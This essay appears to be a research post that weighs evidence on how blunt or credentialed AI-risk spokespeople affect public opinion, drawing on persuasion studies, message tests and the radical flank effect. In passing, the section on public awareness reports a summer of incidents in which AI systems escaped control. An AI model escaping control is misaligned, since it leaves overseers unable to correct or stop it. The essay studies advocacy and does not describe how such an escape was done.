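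His example is about governments talking to one another, and an anxious magazine reader is in a different position. Yudkowsky could have helped that reader by adding a sentence against private violence, without making the threat to governments any vaguer. He says TIME gave him only a day to write the article.

Sherman could drop the image of burning laboratories and still say everything he claimed to believe, but Yudkowsky can't drop the airstrike without hiding part of his policy. Soares's distinction between courageous content and a rude manner is therefore a much better defense of Yudkowsky's sentence than of Sherman's. The complaint about respectability also has some force, because officials discuss military action all the time in phrases like "strong deterrent", and few people accuse them of inspiring arsonists.

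The objections to policing give Yudkowsky's allies no reason to keep quiet if they think the policy is reckless. They can argue in public that it might start a nuclear war, or that it would be wrong to bomb a country that never signed. But if they call the article an incitement to private violence, they accuse him of something he didn't write.

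## What studies show about tone, credentials and radical allies

Yudkowsky's TIME article is one of the few pieces of his that researchers have tested on ordinary readers. In April 2023, they asked 50 Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, had them read the article, and asked again. The average answer rose by 11 percentage points, more than for any of the six other news items in the study.

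This counts against the view that he drives the public away, though 50 readers are too few to settle the matter. The dispute over spokespeople depends partly on factual questions: whether blunt talk of extinction puts people off, whether audiences need a calm speaker with a title, and whether an alarming ally makes moderates look better or worse. Researchers have studied all of these a little, but they have hardly ever varied the speaker in studies about AI.

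### Before and after a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to inform the public about existential risks, ran the April 2023 study and an earlier one. In the earlier study, it recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each group of 50 read or watched a different news item. On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards.

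The second study, the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, tested seven items on 350 Americans. It also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Rise in average estimate of extinction (points) | Rise in average concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | about 8 | 0.7 |
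| TIME, by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 4 | 0.9 |

The two TIME articles make the most useful comparison, because trust in the magazine can't explain the difference in their effects. Yudkowsky wrote one, and Otto Barten, who directs the Observatory, wrote the other with Roman Yampolskiy, a professor of computer science. Readers of Barten and Yampolskiy's article became just as concerned as Yudkowsky's readers, but raised their estimates much less. So Yudkowsky's lack of a degree evidently didn't stop his article from persuading readers.

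This is only weak evidence that he is the better advocate, because the articles made different arguments and groups of 50 are small. The Observatory doesn't say how much individual answers varied, but if the changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average for a group of 50 would have a standard error of 20/√50, or 2.8 points, and the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 4 points. A gap of seven points or more would then appear about one time in twelve even if both articles were equally persuasive.

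The studies also had no control group. People who read about extinction and then answer the same question again may guess which answer the researcher hopes for. A second group that read about something else would have shown how much of the rise came from such guessing. All participants were also paid to finish the article, whereas a magazine reader who can't stand the author can stop reading.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) have since got a similar result in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which tested whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms, as something that thinks and decides. To check that their method could detect a change in opinion, they gave 97 of their 815 American participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's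 effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if the first of these opinions had changed than if it hadn't, which is very strong evidence of a change but a poor guide to its size. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is the question closest to extinction.

Hou and colleagues gave the other participants neutral explanations of AI, half in human terms and half in drier language. The wording made little or no difference. They conclude that readers may care more about the substance of a text than its style. Both versions were calm, so the experiment is weak evidence about despair or goggles, but it is one of the few in which researchers changed only the style of a text about AI.

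A smaller study tested one of the movement's own spokespeople. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard, then had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 points, and none lowered their estimate.

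This audience had chosen to attend an evening about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them would already have agreed with much of it. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. Still, he can't have put off many newcomers, at least among those who stayed and answered. By contrast, two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. That fits the concern of critics who worry most about losing experts, but two people could easily have changed their minds for other reasons.

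In all these studies, participants' views moved, on average, towards the warning. Wilson reports the same in *Effective AI Outreach*, from a pilot in which 100 participants saw short explanations of the risk. If blunt warnings repelled most people, at least one of these averages should have fallen. But an average can rise while a minority turns against the speaker, which is the concern raised in *AI scares and changing public beliefs* and by other critics. At Harvard, 29 people raised their estimates and six lowered them, and nobody checked whether those six had become opponents.

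### Why the extinction message comes last

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. The three messages about existential risk had the lowest average of any theme, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth out of six.

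This kind of test ranks messages against one another, so one has to come last. It doesn't measure how much any message changes what people believe. A man who worries about losing his job will pick the message about jobs, but he might also have signed a petition about extinction if it were the only one offered. So the extinction message can come last even though a magazine article about extinction raises people's estimates by 11 points.

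The Seismic Foundation's own poll suggests that this happens. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite that poll, among others, when they state that around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. People therefore seem about as likely to worry about losing control as about jobs, but to find jobs a better reason to act. They ranked AI as a whole below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

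Trippenbach and colleagues base their claim that people avoid thinking about death on terror management theory, which holds that a reminder of death makes people cling to the worldview they already have. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence of this with AI. They may well be right that a mass campaign should start with jobs, but the test provides very little evidence about whom to send to an interview, because the messages had no speaker.

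In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested messages that combined the subjects. It used dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to recent incidents and finally to catastrophe. In the first round, the part about catastrophe didn't convince conservatives. For the second, Engagious rewrote the script to describe the July break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings they might have dismissed as scaremongering a few weeks earlier now seemed plausible.

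Engagious gives no scores, and it also changed other parts of the script. The second version acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, which is close to Buck Shlegeris's advice to show listeners that you know their starting point. Participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from that admission and how much from Hugging Face.

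Public awareness has also grown while the movement has been arguing about how its spokespeople should behave. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has been asking Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 7% named AI in the first survey, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest, in 2026. The organisation warns against taking the 34% literally, because some participants don't take the questions seriously. But with 300 people per survey, chance alone would rarely produce a jump from 24% to 34%.

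The Observatory guesses that this jump came from faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents in which AI systems escaped control. Anyone who credits Yudkowsky with the increase, or thinks it would have been larger without him, has to explain how they separated his effect from those of ChatGPT and Hugging Face. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the fear that his 2023 appearances would make the subject untouchable.

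### Seven national security professionals

Soares has his own evidence that officials and other prominent people respond well to bluntness. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes the reactions to advance copies of his book with Yudkowsky. Of the about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one, the retired general Jack Shanahan, gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time.

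Soares is open about how he got these names. He and Yudkowsky also emailed famous strangers, including Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied. Many media personalities said they didn't endorse books, though some offered an interview instead. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some of the officials praised the book privately. Nearly everyone with a slight connection to the two men, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, responded warmly. Soares says he tried to keep a table of every attempt, but it "quickly devolved into chaos".

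The five out of seven is the best result from a much larger effort, and Soares chose it after seeing the others. Even if the seven had been a random sample of their profession, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of admirers would run from about 29% to 96%. The sample wasn't random, because the authors chose whom to ask. People also tend to be polite to an author who sends them a book.

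The result does count against the belief that serious people recoil from a plain statement about extinction, since someone who held it would have thought five strong endorsements from this group almost impossible. One of Soares's friends, who had favoured a more cautious approach to legislation, said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what people in Washington would accept.

It doesn't show that bluntness works better than tact, because nobody sent a milder book to another seven professionals for comparison. Public support was also hardest to get from elected officials, the group advocates of caution care about most. The officials' private praise suggests that some of them agree with more than they will say publicly, as Kuran would expect, but it could also be courtesy.

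### Two lessons from one veto

The friend had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that Soares describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. During the drafting, Soares advised the friend and the other drafters to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to propose regulation strong enough to prevent that, but they didn't. The legislature weakened the bill further and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

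The friend thought this showed that Soares's advice had been completely wrong. The bill had needed only Newsom's signature to become law, so the friend reasoned that it must have been slightly too controversial and that watering it down a little more might have saved it. If a bill about safety reports was too much for Newsom, a bill about the end of the world would have had no chance.

Soares thinks the bill failed because it was too mild for anyone to see what it was about. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Both men spoke as if AI were an ordinary young industry. Soares thinks that was a natural mistake, since people who believed everyone was about to die would ask for more than an annual report.

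Neither Cruz nor Vance had any say over a Californian bill, so their remarks can't explain the veto. They are better evidence that the bill did nothing to make national politicians think about extinction. Newsom's own explanation doesn't clearly favour either side, because he might have said the same about a weaker or blunter bill. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for anything risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

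Soares and his friend also seem to have had different goals. The friend wanted a law. Soares recalls thinking that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he warns that hindsight may have shaped this memory. If they did want different things, we can't tell from the veto which of them was right.

Soares concedes that the episode "didn't actually discriminate" between their views. He gives another example in a footnote. When Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, the senator's dismissive tone discouraged some of Soares's friends, while Soares was pleased that he had asked. Evidence like this only helps if people say in advance what would change their minds. His friend has since cautioned that the book's warm reception shows courage working in 2025, when the mood may have been quite different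 from 2023.

### The same words from a different speaker

To test whether credentials matter, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only the speaker, which no study of AI risk has done so far. The closest is Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, an online survey in which 111 AI researchers and engineers each received one of four texts at random. The texts were a measured excerpt by Stuart Russell, an older essay on technological dangers by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk.

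The experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, as people who want credentialed, measured speakers would predict. But it didn't change their beliefs significantly more than the others did, and none of the texts changed them much. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could have missed a small or moderate effect. Russell's excerpt also differed from Aschenbrenner's in argument, subject and mood, not just author. One participant complained that their text contained "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", but we can't know whether they would have said so if the text had carried a professor's name.

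The most effective item in the Observatory's first study seemed to be a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking. One forum reader attributed this to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another pointed out that an article mostly about Hawking had done no better than average, and that most of the clip was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who speaks very smoothly. If the second reader was right, the study's most effective messenger was a good speaker with no scientific standing.

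A message can also cite people with the wrong credentials. In the first round of the Engagious tests, the script gave the worries of Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. All three run AI companies, and in Seismic's poll 42% of people thought AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, against 33% who thought they do. The 2023 extinction statement listed company heads beside independent scientists, but a sceptical audience may give the two groups' views very different weight.

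Outside AI, psychologists have tested how a source's credibility affects persuasion since 1951, when Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles under different names. One article, about whether atomic submarines were practicable, was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all topics, a net 23% of readers moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, and only 7% when they didn't. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

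G. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín reviewed the later experiments in 2004 and found that a distrusted message tends to gain force over time only under certain conditions, chiefly when people learn about the source after taking in the argument. People watching a debate see Yudkowsky's steampunk hat before he speaks, so the damage done by an unimpressive speaker is less likely to fade while the argument stays.

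Chanthika Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of five decades of research found that credible sources are usually more persuasive. But a less credible speaker can do better with listeners who already lean towards the message, perhaps because those listeners feel the need to supply their own arguments. An outsider could therefore be quite good at recruiting sympathetic people but poor at persuading a hostile committee.

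In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found no effect of this kind. They showed 1,601 Americans messages about policies such as paying college athletes, telling some that an AI had written the message and others that a human expert had. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, the messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points whatever the label, even though most participants believed the label. The expert label had no detectable advantage over the AI label, but few people have strong feelings about paying college athletes, and a line of text is a much weaker cue than a face, a voice and a costume.

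These studies suggest that a speaker's standing sometimes matters, but that critics shouldn't assume it matters a lot. The findings apply imperfectly to AI risk because claims about extinction are harder to check than claims about athletes' pay, so credentials may matter more.

### Fear, certainty and a Reddit poll

People who ask for calm are partly asking speakers not to frighten anyone. Researchers have tested that advice extensively in health campaigns. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages worked better than neutral messages or none. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which would put the typical person who saw a frightening message ahead of about 61% of those who hadn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening people reliably backfired, contrary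 to what Trippenbach and colleagues would expect from terror management theory.

Frightening messages worked better when they also told people how to stay safe. A smoker can stop smoking, but someone who hears that AI will kill everyone can only sign a petition or write to a senator, and may not believe that either would help. So the research gives speakers some reason to be alarming, and more reason to avoid sounding as if nothing can be done. Yudkowsky's calls for a treaty fit these findings better than his "Death With Dignity" post.

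In an experiment published in 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people judge witnesses in an imaginary trial. Participants believed the more confident witness until they learned that both had made a mistake, and then preferred the less confident one. A speaker who says extinction is 99% likely may therefore impress people at first but lose more credibility if one of his predictions turns out to be wrong. Nobody would survive to confirm the extinction prediction, so opponents will check his smaller ones.

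In a 2017 study, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. The versions ranged from reporting a finding to demanding a particular policy. The scientist lost some credibility only in the version where he called for more nuclear power stations. Hinton and Bengio can probably ask for strong action on AI without losing credibility as scientists, though calling for airstrikes might damage it.

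*Please be serious* relied on a poll instead. On r/samharris, a Reddit forum for followers of the podcaster Sam Harris, 300 of the 571 people who voted (53%) said not to take Yudkowsky seriously. The voters were not a random sample, though there were enough of them to make the result look respectable. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four points.

But the voters chose whether to take part, and people who admire Yudkowsky or find him ridiculous had more reason to vote than people who had never thought about him. Nobody knows whether his admirers or his detractors were keener to vote. Readers of one podcaster's forum are also an unusual sample of the public, and more votes wouldn't have fixed either problem.

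The poll also asked about only one man. If the same people had voted on Soares, Hinton and Amodei, a dismissal rate of around 30% for each would support the critics, while around 60% would suggest that the forum distrusts anyone who talks about extinction. Without that comparison, the 53% figure doesn't show whether sending someone else would help. A viewer can also decide that a speaker is a crank and still come away more worried about his subject.

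### Radical tactics and radical demands

Even if Yudkowsky puts some people off, he might be helping his more moderate allies. A movement's radical wing can raise or lower support for its moderate wing, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. In 1984, Herbert Haines showed that white donors and foundations gave much more to moderate civil rights organisations as Black radicals became more prominent in the 1960s.

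Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, either animal rights or climate. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but the researchers varied whether the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, and whether it had radical demands.

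Radical tactics by one group increased support for the moderate group, which looked less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with it more. Radical demands had no such effect. Participants seem to have compared the groups mainly by the groups' tactics.

A study of a real protest supports the same conclusion. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days by climbing the gantries above it. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and its support in the whole sample rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was small, and because the news reached the whole country, there was no unexposed group to compare it with. But surveying the same people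 twice makes the link more convincing than two separate polls would.

In a 2020 paper, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people were less supportive of movements that used extreme protest tactics. So a moderate group can gain from its radical neighbours while the radicals, or the movement as a whole, lose support. No effect on public support could justify an attack like the one on Altman's house.

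Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI. Even if the results do carry over, Yudkowsky's defenders can't use them to argue that he makes Amodei look reasonable. His tactics are very moderate, since he writes books and goes on podcasts. His main demand is radical, a worldwide halt that governments would enforce by bombing if necessary, but radical demands did nothing for the moderates in these experiments. The argument would work better for Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

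His clothes and despair are neither tactics nor demands, and the researchers didn't study anything like them. They might produce a similar contrast, as the commenter who compared him to Richard Stallman hoped, or they might just make the subject seem silly.

The experiments also may not apply to viewers who take Yudkowsky for the whole movement, which is the worry in *Please be serious*. Participants read about two groups and could see that they were separate, but these viewers have nobody to compare him with. Putting more moderates on television would address that, whether or not he stays on it. By 2026 there were many more of them, so a viewer was more likely to have seen someone else.

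Radical demands may also work slowly, by making a milder demand seem like a compromise. Amodei's case for responsible scaling policies, which Leahy and Gabe complained about, may be an example. Whether this helped the movement depends on whether you wanted the policies or the moratorium.

### An experiment that would settle more of it

Researchers could answer much of this with one actor and one script. The script would say that superintelligence will probably kill everyone and that governments should stop companies from building it. The actor would deliver it as a self-taught theorist in goggles, as the same theorist in a grey jacket, and as a prize-winning professor in the same jacket. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of clothing, and comparing the last two would show the effect of credentials. He would record each version once calmly and once in obvious despair. Six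 groups would each watch one of the resulting films, and a seventh would watch something unrelated.

Viewers should be free to stop watching, because nothing in the third minute can persuade someone who would have left after two. Afterwards they would estimate the risk, say whether they supported a halt, and get a link to a real petition, so that the researchers could count signatures as well as opinions. Then everyone would watch the same short clip of a moderate advocate asking for safety inspections and say how much they trusted her. The viewers who saw the man in goggles should trust her less than the seventh group does if he damages his allies' reputations, and more if he makes her look sensible.

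The researchers would have to survey participants again about four weeks later, because the gap Hovland and Weiss found between trusted and untrusted sources had vanished by then. They would need about 390 people per film for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two films. If 30% dropped out before the second survey, each group would have to start with about 560 people, or roughly 3,900 across all seven groups. The first round would cost about $65,000 at $16.50 per participant, the amount Hou and colleagues paid for a longer session. Adding a second script with a milder claim would show whether content matters more than manner, but would nearly double the cost.

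An actor in the films wouldn't have Yudkowsky's fame, and a sample of the public can't represent legislators' staff or machine learning researchers, who would need a smaller, separate study. But both sides could write down their predictions before anyone watched the films, which Soares and his friend had no chance to do with SB 1047.
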